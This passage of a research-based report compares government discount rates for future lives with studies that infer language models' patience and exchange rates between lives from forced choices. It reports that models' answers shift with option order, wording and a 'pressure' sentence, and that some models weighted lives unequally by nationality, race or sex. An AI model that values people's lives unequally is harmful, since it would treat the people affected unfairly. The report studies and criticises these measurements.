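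Researchers outside the agency have continued to make such estimates. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* defends the peer-reviewed methods EPA had used for decades. In November 2026, the organization's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimated that weaker federal rules for cars and power plants, some final and some only proposed, would cause 95,000 early deaths between 2032 and 2050. For the power plant rules alone, the researchers valued the lost health benefits at more than double the savings EPA had estimated.

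EPA puts no money value on those deaths, so they add nothing to the total at either discount rate. If it did, the choice of rate would matter a good deal, because some of the deaths are more than twenty years away. A death in 2050 would count for about half as much as one in 2026 at 3 per cent, and about a fifth as much at 7 per cent.

### Britain and the Netherlands

In the 2022 edition of the Green Book, its manual for judging public spending, the British Treasury set a standard discount rate of 3.5 per cent a year and a lower rate of 1.5 per cent for health and risks to life. The difference follows from the Ramsey formula, in which economic growth accounts for 2 of the 3.5 points. The Treasury dropped those 2 points for health because an extra year of life does rich people as much good as poor people, whereas an extra pound does rich people less good.

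The Treasury attributed 1 point of the remaining 1.5 to the risk of catastrophes and other upheavals that would wipe out a project's benefits, and 0.5 to pure time preference. Discounting for pure time preference alone would make 100 lives saved now equal to 113 saved in 25 years. The Treasury also lowered its rates for distant effects, with the health rate falling to 1.29 per cent after 30 years and 1.07 per cent after 75. Under this schedule, one life saved now equals 3.6 saved in a century, compared with 4.4 at a constant 1.5 per cent.

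The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the English health service on which treatments to fund, set a rate of 3.5 per cent for both costs and health benefits in its 2022 manual. If a vaccine given to teenagers prevents cancers 30 years later, each year of healthy life gained then counts for 0.64 of a year today at the Treasury's health rate, but for only 0.36 at NICE's. Discounting hardly affects treatments that help people at once, so NICE's higher rate puts prevention at a disadvantage.

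Until 2004, NICE discounted costs at 6 per cent and health benefits at 1.5 per cent, which strongly favoured prevention. When it reviewed its methods before the 2022 manual, it found an evidence-based case for using 1.5 per cent for both, but kept 3.5 per cent because of the wider consequences of a change for health spending. The manual lets NICE's committees consider 1.5 per cent for a treatment only if patients would otherwise die or have a very severely impaired life, and the treatment is likely to restore them to full or nearly full health for a very long time. A one-off gene therapy for a fatal childhood disease might qualify, but a vaccine for healthy teenagers would not, although most of its benefits also come decades after the cost.

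The Netherlands went further than NICE in separating the two rates. From 2006, Dutch guidelines for judging medicines set 4 per cent for costs and 1.5 per cent for health, and the 2016 edition kept both. At these rates, a euro spent in 30 years counts as 31 cents today, while a year of healthy life gained then counts as 64 per cent of a year today. A programme whose costs and health gains both fall 30 years from now therefore looks about twice as good value as the same programme today. Supporters of a common rate object to this result, but it is reasonable if people in 30 years would pay about twice as much for a year of health as people would today.

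### The Global Burden of Disease

The Global Burden of Disease study adds the years of life that people lose by dying early to the years they live in poor health. Its 2010 edition, published in 2012, dropped the study's 3 per cent discount rate.

The researchers had discounted each lost year back to the date of the death, so the change mainly affected how deaths at different ages compare. If a baby and a 60-year-old would both have lived to 80, the baby loses 80 years and the 60-year-old loses 20, so without discounting the baby's death counts four times as much. At 3 per cent, the losses are about 30 and 15 years, so the baby's death counts only about twice as much. At the same time, the researchers dropped the extra weight that early editions had given to years lived in young adulthood. As a result, diseases that kill young children made up a larger share of the total burden, even though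 the number of deaths had not changed.

The study measures health without comparing it with costs, so its researchers can use a discount rate of zero without deciding how to treat money. A finance ministry or a regulator can't avoid that decision so easily.

### Official rates turned into lives

The table shows how many later lives would equal one life now if a government applied its rate directly to lives. Each rate is constant and compounds annually. The last row gives the medians from the American telephone polls of 1990 and 1991.

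| Yearly rate | Where officials or researchers have used it | 5 years | 25 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | Health in the 2022 Green Book; health in the Dutch guidelines | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 4.4 |
| 2% | Circular A-4, 2023 version | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 7.2 |
| 3% | Circular A-4, 2003 version, lower rate; early Global Burden of Disease studies | 1.2 | 2.1 | 4.4 | 19 |
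| 3.5% | NICE, 2022 manual | 1.2 | 2.4 | 5.6 | 31 |
| 7% | Circular A-4, 2003 version, higher rate | 1.4 | 5.4 | 29 | 868 |
| | Median in the polls | 2.3 | 6 | 11 | 44 or 45 |

At 5 years, the median respondent discounted later lives far more than any of these governments would. The median is close to the 7 per cent row at 25 years, but much closer to the 3.5 per cent row at 100 years. At 100 years, a regulator using 7 per cent would require about twenty times as many later lives as the median respondent did. No constant rate can match the polls at every horizon. A rate that falls over time fits the pattern better, but the Green Book's rate starts at 1.5 per cent and the public's at about 17 per cent.

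The choice between saving 100 lives now and 200 in 25 years also depends on the rate. At 2 per cent, the later lives count as 122, so the later programme is better. At 3 per cent they count as about 96, which makes the present programme slightly better, and at 7 per cent they count as only 37. OMB's return to the 2003 rates therefore changed which programme an analyst would favour, if the analyst applied the rates to lives.

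American regulators usually apply discount rates to the amount people would pay for a smaller risk of dying, which may grow as people become richer. Suppose the value of preventing a death rises by 1 per cent a year and the agency discounts at 3 per cent. The agency then in effect discounts later lives at about 2 per cent a year, so about 7 lives saved in 100 years count as much as one saved now. If the agency left out the growth in value, it would take about 19, even though the official rate would still be 3 per cent.

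The poll respondents also answered a different question, since nobody asked them to put a price on a smaller risk. The 3 per cent rate in Circular A-4 mostly reflects the return on government bonds, so it is not evidence that officials think people in the future matter less. Similarly, a median of 45 lives in a century does not show that the public would support a particular rate for regulations. The table can show whether a chooser's answers are close to what an official rate implies, but not whether the chooser had the same reasons.

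## How language models trade money now against money later

A language model has no official discount rate, so researchers infer one from its choices, as pollsters did for the public in the telephone polls. Most researchers have asked models about money instead of lives. Money comes in any amount, so a researcher can raise the later sum in small steps until the model's choice changes. Models can also answer the same questionnaires about money that psychologists have given people since the 1990s.

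Choices about money are an imperfect test of patience. A perfectly patient person who can earn 5 per cent a year at a bank would take $1,000 today over $1,040 in a year. Inflation or doubt about the payment can also affect the choice. A model also never receives the money, as Ozer and Nti (2026) acknowledge about their own experiment in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*. They treat a model's discount rate as a description of its answers, not as evidence that it feels temptation. Calling a model patient means only that it tends to choose the larger, later sum.

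### From single choices to a discount curve

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave models a choice between $1,000 now and a sum of between $500 and $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. The models had to answer with only "A" or "B". In most of their experiments, the researchers asked each question ten times and put the options in both orders. Because a model's answers can vary between attempts, repeating the question shows how often it chose the later sum.

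At any one delay, that share should rise from almost nothing to almost everything as the later sum grows. The researchers fitted a logistic curve, which has the shape of a stretched S, to these choices. In its simplest form it is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(m − M)))

where P is the probability of choosing the later sum, m is that sum as a multiple of $1,000, and s sets how abruptly the choice changes. When m equals M, the exponent is zero and P is one half, so M is the indifference point.

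In an illustrative case, a model chooses $1,200 in a year over $1,000 now in 10 per cent of its answers, $1,500 in 50 per cent and $1,800 in 90 per cent. M is then 1.5, a dollar in a year is worth 1/1.5 or 67 cents now, and the implied discount rate is ln 1.5, or 41 per cent a year. Repeating the calculation at each delay gives a discount curve for that model. The telephone polls could not give a curve for one person, because each respondent answered only two questions about timing. A 50 per cent share here means that one model's answers are evenly split, rather than the public's, as in the polls.

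The researchers then fitted an exponential and a hyperbolic curve to each model's results and compared the average errors. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, only the hyperbola followed the results closely. Across models, higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general academic knowledge, went with a better fit for the hyperbola and a worse fit for the exponential curve. Less randomness in the more capable models' answers can't fully explain this trend, because it should have improved both fits. The researchers left out models whose answers gave no consistent curve, so the trend doesn't cover them.

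### What the shape leaves open

Mazeika and colleagues thought the trend highly significant. They argued that a hyperbola gives more weight to the long term, so the larger models "place considerable weight on future value". This doesn't follow from the fit, which concerns only the shape of the curve, because the weight on a distant dollar also depends on how steep the curve is. For example, a chooser whose weights follow 1/(1 + 4t) exactly, with t in years, counts a dollar in five years as less than 5 cents. Someone who discounts exponentially at 3 per cent a year counts it as 86 cents, and gives more weight than the hyperbolic chooser to any dollar due within about 230 years.

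The argument does work for two curves that agree in the near term. If a dollar in five years is worth 50 cents today on both a hyperbola and an exponential curve, a dollar in 50 years is worth 9 cents on the hyperbola and a tenth of a cent on the exponential curve. But the researchers asked only about delays of up to five years.

When people's choices produce a curve of the same shape, economists usually take it as a sign of short-run impatience, because it can produce preference reversals. Measuring how much weight GPT-4o gives to money in five years requires its indifference point at five years, because the name of the best-fitting curve doesn't specify that weight.

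### Answers that depend on the order

A model that always answers with the same letter can also produce a 50 per cent share. Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between $3,000 and a car, and it answered "A" whichever option was listed first. At $10,000 it chose the money in both orders, and at $1,000 it chose the car in both. They concluded that GPT-4o answers "A" when it is indifferent but has to pick a letter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B" instead. Averaging over both orders turns either habit into an even split, and it made the researchers' fitted values much better at predicting choices left out of the fitting.

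If they are right, such a model is indifferent over a range of sums rather than at one point. Suppose it always answers "A" when the later sum is between 1.5 and 3 times the sum now, with a delay of one year. A researcher who always listed the later sum first would see a switch at 1.5 and calculate a rate of 41 per cent. One who always listed it second would see a switch at 3 and calculate 110 per cent. Asking in both orders gives a rate in between, but the model's choices don't support any one rate in the range over the others.

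When only one option achieves the stated aim, indifference can't excuse a choice that changes with the order of the options. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, tested this by asking 30 models to choose between an investment paying $20,000 in six months and one paying $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000 in ten years. Nine-tenths of the questions stated a deadline, from one month to 50 years away, for the outcome to count. With a deadline of one, two or five years, the ten-year investment pays out too late, so the coherent choice is the $20,000. The researchers varied the order, labels, sums and wording to produce 960 questions for each model.

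Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, chose the investment that would miss the deadline in about half of these cases, mostly because it picked whichever option came first. When the researchers swapped the order of the options, it chose the same investment in only 6 per cent of cases at one and five years, and in none at two years. The size of the later payment made almost no difference.

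The only models to reach 95 to 100 per cent coherence were frontier models, including the Claude models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and o3. Most freely downloadable models about the size of the small Qwen or smaller scored under 50 per cent.

The small model did represent the deadline internally. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues examined its activations, the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer, they found time horizons arranged in order from seconds to centuries. Just before the model began its reply, this ordering was replaced by a simple split between the short-term and the long-term option. The researchers could also shift its choices in either direction by adding a fixed pattern to the activations. At most, this raised the odds of a long-term answer about 3.4 times. A model can therefore represent a length of time quite precisely but make little use of it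 when choosing.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also doubt that the Claude models reasoned about the deadline. These models almost never chose the ten-year investment when the deadline was under ten years, and almost always chose it at ten, which the researchers attribute to a simple cutoff rule. But the later investment always paid out at exactly ten years, so a model that understood the task would have switched at the same point. Varying the payment date would separate the two explanations. The researchers also cite the fact that the smaller Claude models became sensitive to the order of the options at deadlines of 20 and 50 years. Both investments paid out in time at those deadlines, so the models may again have been indifferent between them.

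The questions without a deadline are a better measure of patience, because passing this test shows only that a model can apply a deadline. GPT-5.4 chose the ten-year investment in 62.5 per cent of these questions when the investment paid $100,000, and in all of them when it paid $300,000 or more. Waiting nine and a half more years for five times the money is worthwhile at any discount rate below 17 per cent a year, so the model's rate was probably somewhat lower than that. In the 1991 national survey, Americans discounted money at about 10 per cent a year over ten years, and a person with that rate would have waited for all three sums. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the later investment in 62 per cent of the questions without a deadline, almost the same share as GPT-5.4 at $100,000. However, it chose that investment 100 per cent of the time when it was listed second and 23 per cent of the time when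 it was listed first.

### Are models more patient than people?

The first studies found models less patient than people. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (Goli and Singh, 2023) found this for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one set of questions, the answers implied discount rates of about 170 to 220 per cent a year, which makes a dollar in a year worth 31 to 37 cents now. The rates were lower when the questions were in languages such as German, whose speakers often use the present tense for future events.

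Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, used sums of up to $1,000 and delays from one month to 50 years, a far wider range than most later studies used. They fitted a hyperbola to choices in 217 settings and found that every model discounted money more steeply than people do. They judged the models largely irrational about time, though they acknowledged that there is no agreed rational rate for comparison. Because they assumed a hyperbola, their result does not help decide between the two kinds of curve.

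Two studies from 2026 found the opposite. Both used the Monetary Choice Questionnaire, which the psychologist Kris Kirby and colleagues published in 1999 in a study of heroin users. It has 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one days to months later. The scoring uses the common hyperbolic formula, in which a dollar after D days is worth 1/(1 + kD) today and a higher k means more impatience. Each item has a value of k at which both options are equally good. For $54 today or $55 in 117 days, it is (55/54 − 1)/117, or about 0.00016. For $11 today or $30 in a week, it is about 0.25. Choosing the smaller sum implies a k above the item's value, so taking the $11 shows much more impatience than taking the $54. The respondent's score is the k that fits the most answers.

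Rios-Sialer and colleagues obtained a k of 0.0025 for Qwen3-4B and 0.0016 for each of Qwen3-8B, Claude and Gemini. In Kirby's study, people who did not use drugs averaged about 0.013 and heroin users 0.025. The "default" versions of the two Qwen models were instructed to answer as a 35-year-old with a stable job and average finances. When the instructions instead described a heroin user in treatment, k rose by a factor of about 1.6. This is not far from the twofold difference between Kirby's two groups, but k remained well below either group's average.

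Ozer and Nti gave the questionnaire to seven more recent models in September 2026, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3. Each model answered it 30 times with no instructions about who it was. The researchers shuffled the questions and put the immediate sum first in half of the runs. Models may have seen the questionnaire in training, so the researchers multiplied every sum by 1.3 in half of the runs. Each model's median k was between 0.0003 and 0.006, so all seven were more patient than Kirby's comparison group.

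The early and late studies disagree partly because of the human figures. The table shows several results as implied discount rates, with continuous compounding.

| Who answered | Delay | Value today of $1 later | Implied yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, in Goli and Singh's study | 1 year | 31 to 37 cents | 100 to 117% |
| Thaler's subjects, $15 now | 1 year | 30 cents | 120% |
| Seven models in September 2026 | 100 days | 63 to 97 cents | 11 to 172% |
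| Qwen3-8B, Claude and Gemini, k of 0.0016 | 100 days | 86 cents | 54% |
| Qwen3-4B, k of 0.0025 | 100 days | 80 cents | 81% |
| Kirby's comparison group, k of 0.013 | 100 days | 43 cents | 304% |
| American households in 1991, $10,000 now | 5 years | 37 cents | 20% |

The GPT model that Goli and Singh found very impatient discounted a year's delay slightly less than Thaler's subjects did. If the curve for Kirby's comparison group extended to a year, those people would value a dollar due then at 17 cents today, about half as much as GPT did. A model with the same answers could therefore count as impatient in one paper and patient in another. Even the patient models have discount rates that would be extraordinarily high in a cost-benefit analysis, because short delays and small sums produce high rates in both people and models.

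### How firm are the questionnaire scores?

Rios-Sialer and colleagues checked the two Qwen models' questionnaire scores in a second way. They kept each item's immediate sum and delay fixed and varied the later sum, up to 20 times the immediate sum, to find where the model's choice changed. They found a switching point on 26 of the 27 items for Qwen3-4B, with a median k of 0.018. This was seven times the model's questionnaire score and higher than the k of Kirby's comparison group. For Qwen3-8B they found a switching point on only 8 items, with a median k of 0.057.

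A low score on the questionnaire evidently doesn't guarantee patience when the sums change. One reason is that the scoring assigns a k to everyone, even someone who ignores delay. Someone who always took the larger sum would fit the lowest possible k perfectly. In a pilot for Ozer and Nti's study, a Qwen model took the later sum on all 27 items, and its output gave as reasons that an AI has no immediate financial need and no "subjective time preference".

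Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested whether models respond to delay in the right direction at all. They varied both the delay d and the premium r, which is the percentage by which the later sum exceeds the earlier one. They then estimated the probability of waiting as a logistic function of

b₀ + b₁d + b₂r

where the three values of b are numbers estimated from the model's choices. The model is indifferent when this sum is zero, which happens at a premium of −(b₀ + b₁d)/b₂. For anyone who discounts the future, b₁ is negative and b₂ positive, so the premium needed for indifference rises with the delay. For Qwen3-4B it fell. The longer the model had to wait, the less compensation it required. No positive discount rate describes that, whether it is constant or falls with time. The larger Qwen3-8B asked for more compensation at longer delays, as expected,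 though it discounted only weakly over short ones.

In Tak and colleagues' questions about gambles, models that reasoned before answering usually chose the option with the highest average payoff, even when not told to. If a model similarly compared only the dollar amounts of payments due at different times, it would seem extremely patient even though it had ignored the delay. This may explain some of the low scores on Kirby's questionnaire.

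### How much a sentence can change

A model's score also depends on what comes before the questions. In another part of their experiment, Ozer and Nti let a model answer the whole questionnaire, then told it to think that it was under pressure and asked for its honest responses to the same questions. On average, k rose by a factor of 12.6. An increase that large would raise a model's k from 0.001 to the level of Kirby's comparison group, so one added sentence can remove the difference between models and people.

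The same words had a much smaller effect at the start of a fresh conversation, raising k by a factor of only 2.8. Most of that increase came from four of the seven models, and k did not change for GPT-5.6, Kimi and Claude Sonnet. A description of repeated failure and criticism that did not use the word "pressure" raised k by a factor of 1.4, but this effect disappeared when the researchers excluded questionnaires with the same letter for every answer. They concluded that a model tends to treat a repeated question as a request for a different answer. If so, researchers who measure a model twice in one conversation are partly measuring how readily it changes its answers.

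In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) told 12 models to be either "future-oriented" or "present-oriented" and compared their answers. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini, a small model from xAI, shifted strongly as instructed. GPT-4o and some others discounted more heavily when told to be future-oriented. The two responsive models also favoured later payment in the role of a finance minister and earlier payment when the prompt described a disaster. Telling a model that it was a person in Iran, Europe or the United States made no clear difference.

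The sums in this study were tiny, for example 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks. A person might take the 19 cents just to be done with it, but the formula turns that choice into a discount rate of more than 67 per cent a year. Each model received a list of eight choices and had to name the first one at which it would switch to the later payment. This format hid inconsistency, because even a model that would go back and forth if given each choice separately had to name a single switching point. The larger Grok model and Google's Gemma gave the same reply in every trial, which could mean steady preferences but more likely means that they did not follow the instructions.

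### Patience in a job search

In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a US Federal Reserve working paper, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) inferred models' patience from a job-search problem in which the delay is implicit. The model plays an unemployed worker who collects a daily benefit and receives one job offer a day. Accepting an offer fixes the wage permanently, while rejecting it means another day on the benefit and the chance of a better offer the next day. A more patient worker therefore holds out for a higher wage.

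A simplified example shows how to infer a discount factor from such choices. Suppose the benefit is $50 a day and every offer is either $100 or $110 a day, with equal probability. A worker who rejects $100 gives up $50 today for an even chance of $10 more every day from tomorrow. The worker should reject the offer if income tomorrow counts for more than about 91 per cent of income today. A model that rejects $100 therefore has a discount factor above about 0.91 per day, and one that accepts it has a lower one. In the experiment, offers followed a bell curve and the worker had some chance of dying each day, which also lowers the value of waiting.

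Before estimating a discount factor, Cook and colleagues checked whether the answers made sense for any worker, patient or not. A sensible worker rejects wages below some point and accepts wages above it. The researchers allowed for occasional slips, but they discarded a set of answers if random choice described it better, if the model accepted low wages more often than high ones, or if it slipped more than half the time on either side of that point. Nearly all the models sometimes accepted a permanent wage below the benefit, a mistake that impatience can't explain, though larger models did so less often.

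Cook and colleagues found the models' answers to the job-search problem harder to reconcile with stable preferences than those in their simpler experiments, in which models divided money between themselves and someone else. Many models also recognised the job search as a textbook problem, so the researchers rewrote it as a decision about when to sell a good or a financial asset. The basic version of the job search is also harder to interpret as a test of patience because it told the model to "maximize your lifetime income". A worker following that instruction would value a dollar next month as much as a dollar today, apart from the risk of dying first. A low discount factor in that version may therefore reflect poor calculation more than impatience.

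### Why the results disagree

The evidence can't establish that models have become more patient since 2023, because the early studies used different questions and none of the later ones gave the 2023 and 2026 models the same test. Their consistency has improved more clearly. In the deadline test, frontier models did far better than small ones, and Tak and colleagues found the expected response to delay in an 8-billion-parameter model but not in a 4-billion-parameter one from the same family. A result from a small Qwen model is therefore weak evidence about GPT or Claude, even when the questions are identical.

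Mazyaki and colleagues asked about delays of weeks, Kirby's questionnaire covers days to months, and Mazeika and colleagues asked about delays of up to five years. These differences would produce different discount rates even if every model had the same preferences. On a hyperbolic curve with k at 0.0016 per day, the implied annual rate is 57 per cent for a four-week delay and 27 per cent for a five-year delay.

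Reasoning before answering also has mixed effects. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to reason briefly before choosing, the number of items with a switching point fell from 26 to 10, because the model kept taking the money now almost regardless of how much more it could get by waiting. It chose $31 today over $620 in a week, explaining that money now is useful for "immediate needs or opportunities". With Qwen3-8B, the number rose from 8 to 12. In the job search, the versions of Microsoft's Phi-4 with extra training in reasoning accepted wages below the benefit more often than the ordinary version did. But in Mazyaki and colleagues' study, the two models that followed instructions about time orientation were both reasoning models.

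A model does not always choose for the reasons it writes before answering. In the role of a heroin user, Qwen3-4B argued for taking $47 today over a later sum, whether that sum was $924 or $925. It then chose the $47 when the later sum was $924, but chose the later sum when it was $925.

Ozer and Nti's baseline is the best-controlled evidence on recent models because they repeated the questionnaire in fresh conversations, shuffled the questions and altered the sums. In it, models in use in September 2026 usually accepted a delay of days or months for a moderately larger sum, and did so more readily than Kirby's comparison group. But the questionnaire's waits last months at most, while the Maryland poll asked about 25 and 100 years.

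## How language models weigh numbers of lives and the interests of future people

Researchers have also asked models which of two groups of people to save, though almost always without a delay. Mazeika and colleagues, who fitted a hyperbolic curve to GPT-4o's choices about money, used the same kind of forced choice to compare lives. From the answers they calculated exchange rates, meaning how many lives of one kind a model's choices imply are equal in value to one life of another kind. The method could in principle produce an indifference point for future lives by comparing lives saved now with lives saved in 25 years.

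### From choices to an exchange rate

In a typical question, the researchers described two outcomes, 600 Christians or 500 Muslims saved from terminal illness, and asked the model which "implied state of the world" it would prefer. As in the money experiment, the model could answer only "A" or "B", and the researchers averaged its answers over both orders of the options.

They then gave every outcome a utility, a number that is higher the more readily the model chooses that outcome. "600 Christians saved" has its own utility, separate from that of "500 Christians saved". Because a model's answers vary, the researchers treated each utility as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the model chooses outcome x over outcome y is then

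P = Φ[(μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)]

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 and 0.5 and both variances are 0.125, the model should choose x in 84 per cent of its answers. The researchers didn't need to ask about every pair. They concentrated on outcomes that seemed close in utility or that they had compared only a few times, and chose the means and variances that best fitted all the answers together.

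The next step relates utility to the number of lives. For each group X, the researchers fitted the curve

U(N) = a ln N + b

where N is the number of people saved, b is the utility of saving one person, and the slope a measures how strongly the model responds to larger numbers. On this curve, going from 10 lives to 100 adds as much utility as going from 100 to 1,000. GPT-4o's utilities often followed such a curve closely. When a group's utilities didn't, the researchers left the group out, so the published ratios cover only the groups that suited the method.

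Two groups are equally good when their curves give the same utility. Setting the utility of N lives of kind X equal to that of M lives of kind Y, and solving for M, gives

M = e^((b_X − b_Y)/a_Y) × N^(a_X/a_Y)

If the slopes are equal, the exponent on N is 1 and the ratio M/N is the same however many lives are at stake. Otherwise, the ratio changes with N. The table shows this for lives now and lives in 25 years, using invented curves under which one life now is as good as two later. Both slopes are 1 in the first case, and the slope for later lives is 0.8 in the second.

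| Lives now | Later lives as good, equal slopes | Implied yearly rate | Later lives as good, unequal slopes | Implied yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.8% | 2 | 2.8% |
| 100 | 200 | 2.8% | 632 | 7.4% |
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 2.8% | 200,000 | 12.0% |

In the second case, where the slopes differ, there is no single discount rate for future lives, even at one horizon. The same model would appear patient when asked about single lives but impatient when asked about thousands. Unequal slopes are quite plausible, because a chooser may respond less to the number of future people than to the number of present people. Americans surveyed by Law and colleagues barely reacted when the later programme saved ten people instead of one. Mazeika and colleagues published one ratio for each pair of groups, which fully describes the trade-off only if the slopes match.

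The logarithm does not by itself make a model undervalue large numbers of people. With equal slopes, it ranks any two groups exactly as a chooser would who counted every life and gave each kind a fixed weight. It matters when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose one programme certainly saves 100 people and another has an even chance of saving 1,000 or only one. The second saves about 500 on average, but its average utility on a logarithmic curve with a slope of 1 is 3.5, against 4.6 for the first. A model that followed this curve would choose the certain 100. Programmes with distant benefits are usually the riskier ones, so such a model could favour the present without giving later lives any less weight. (This assumes that the utility of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, which Mazeika and colleagues found to be closer to the truth for larger models.)

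### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

The ratios attracted attention because they were so unequal. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly 10 American lives for one Japanese life, and roughly 10 Christian lives for the life of one atheist. They noted that the model might deny any such preference when asked directly, and described the results as "deeply ingrained biases".

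One critic reran the experiment with the researchers' released code, then changed the question to state who would die as well as who would be saved. One option now saved 600 Christians while 500 Muslims died, and the other saved the 500 Muslims while the 600 Christians died. With the new wording, the inequality shrank considerably.

| GPT-4o's exchange rate | Original wording | Wording that also states who dies |
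|---|---|---|
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| American lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Atheist lives per Muslim life | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Japanese lives per Nigerian life | 1.9 | 1.2 |

The order of the groups stayed the same, but the critic doubted that the method could distinguish a ratio of 1.4 from equality, given its noise.

The critic proposed that a model may read the original question as asking which piece of news is more welcome. News about a rescue also carries information about the rest of the world. If someone in Nigeria survives malaria, that is just good news, because malaria is common there. If someone in the United States survives malaria, the disease may have started to spread there. A person could reasonably prefer the news from Nigeria while valuing both lives equally.

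The paper's first author replied that the researchers had meant the model to compare two states of the world, each judged against a normal baseline. A question that also states who dies describes different states, so one would expect different utilities. The author agreed that the paper should have made this clearer, but thought the malaria example was irrelevant because people die of terminal illness everywhere. The ratios had also changed little when the researchers specified that the people "would otherwise die".

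This reply supports the measurement better than the interpretation. The ratios are alarming only if they apply to decisions about who dies, such as a planner's choice to fund one programme and not another. The wording that states both consequences is closer to that choice, and it produced the more equal ratios. The author also conceded that the models have no single utility function, and said that letting them reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to 1. A ratio of 10 therefore describes GPT-4o's immediate answers to one form of question.

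Mazeika and colleagues had tested whether the models' utilities depended on wording. They translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, changed the labels on the options and placed the questions after long software logs. The utilities from the different versions were highly correlated. But the alternative phrasings did not state who would die, and the ratios can change greatly even when the correlation is high. If the slope of each curve were 0.3, a ratio of 5.9 would come from a utility difference of 0.53 and a ratio of 1.4 from a difference of 0.10. Utilities in the experiment ran from about −3 to 3, so a shift of less than half a point within that range would remove most of the inequality.

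*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) describes an experiment that used the same countries but added a neutral option, so the model could decline to choose. GPT-4o then consistently valued lives equally across nationalities. But it apparently leans towards some groups when it has to pick one. If it had merely answered "A" whenever it was indifferent, averaging over both orders would have produced an even split and a ratio of 1. Whether its forced choices or its neutral answers count as its view depends on whether the decision at hand allows a tie.

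### Newer models in October 2025

In October 2025, an independent writer used a similar method on about ten newer models and found that the inequality remained. The questions again concerned people saved from terminal illness, but this time they compared people by race, sex and immigration status.

Only xAI's Grok 4 Fast gave roughly equal weight to people of every race and sex. GPT-5 gave nearly equal weight to all racial groups except white people, whose lives it weighted at about a twentieth of the others. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.1 showed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5's weights varied more between groups, with white lives weighted at an eighth of black lives and an eighteenth of South Asian lives. All the models except Grok 4 Fast gave women's lives more weight than men's. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, weighted a man's life at about two-thirds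 of a woman's, and GPT-5 Mini at less than a quarter.

The objection about wording also applies to these figures, since the method was similar, and one result strengthens it. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked "undocumented immigrants" above every other immigration category and "illegal aliens" second from the bottom, though the two labels describe largely the same people. A single weight on those people's lives can't explain both rankings. The model seems to have responded to the tone of the label, perhaps because of how writers in its training data use each phrase. Similarly, "future generations" and "people who will die of pollution in 2050" might produce different exchange rates even if they referred to the same people.

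The same procedure gave Grok 4 Fast ratios close to 1, so the method doesn't always produce unequal ratios. It could have done so if, for example, the curve-fitting had turned small random differences into large ratios. But a model could weigh all living people equally, whatever their race or sex, and still give less weight to people born later.

### Agreement with impartial principles

Researchers have also measured models' moral views by asking how far they agree with general statements. Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025), in *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, gave 15 models the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a questionnaire psychologists use to measure agreement with utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever produces the most well-being, counting everyone's equally. Five of the nine statements concern impartial beneficence, the idea that we should help others as much as we can,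 whoever they are. The other four concern instrumental harm, hurting some people to help a larger number.

The models rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and the researchers let them reason before answering. The researchers asked about each statement in six formats, some with the scale reversed, because the presentation of the options affected a model's answers. They repeated each format ten times and averaged the answers.

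Of the 14 models whose answers on impartial beneficence were consistent enough to use, 11 scored above the public's average of 3.65. Google's small Gemma model scored highest, at 6.14, but the larger models were closer to the public's average or below it. GPT-4 scored 3.64, Gemini 1.5 Pro 3.15 and Claude 3 Opus 3.13, so on average these three disagreed slightly with the statements. All the models are at least two years old, and the larger models' lower scores give no reason to assume that today's much more capable ones are strongly impartial. Most models also rejected instrumental harm more firmly than people did.

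The result did not seem to depend on the nine statements used. The researchers wrote 90 more with the help of GPT-4 and three experts on utilitarianism, and nine models gave similar answers to the new set. The public's average came from only 282 people, most of whom had been to college, but a Latin American survey of more than 15,000 people produced a similar average, 3.88.

A high score is still little evidence of how a model weighs the interests of future people. Utilitarians hold that distance in time should make no difference, but none of the nine statements mentions it. The closest is that people should care about "all human beings on the planet equally", which, read literally, leaves out anyone not yet born. Other statements require large sacrifices, such as giving a kidney to a stranger. A model may disagree with those because they are too demanding, even if it weighs the stranger's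 life as heavily as anyone's.

Even a model that agreed outright that future people count equally could choose either programme in the survey question. Like some poll respondents, it might choose to save the 100 lives now because it expected medicine to improve. It might also regard leaving the 100 to die as a harm that the later benefit could not justify, consistent with the models' rejection of instrumental harm. Agreeing that future people count equally rules out pure time preference as a reason for choosing the present, but it does not specify how many later lives would equal one life now, which is needed to calculate a discount rate. The Americans who wanted government to consider many future generations did not give such a number either.

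### Future-focused and present-focused answers

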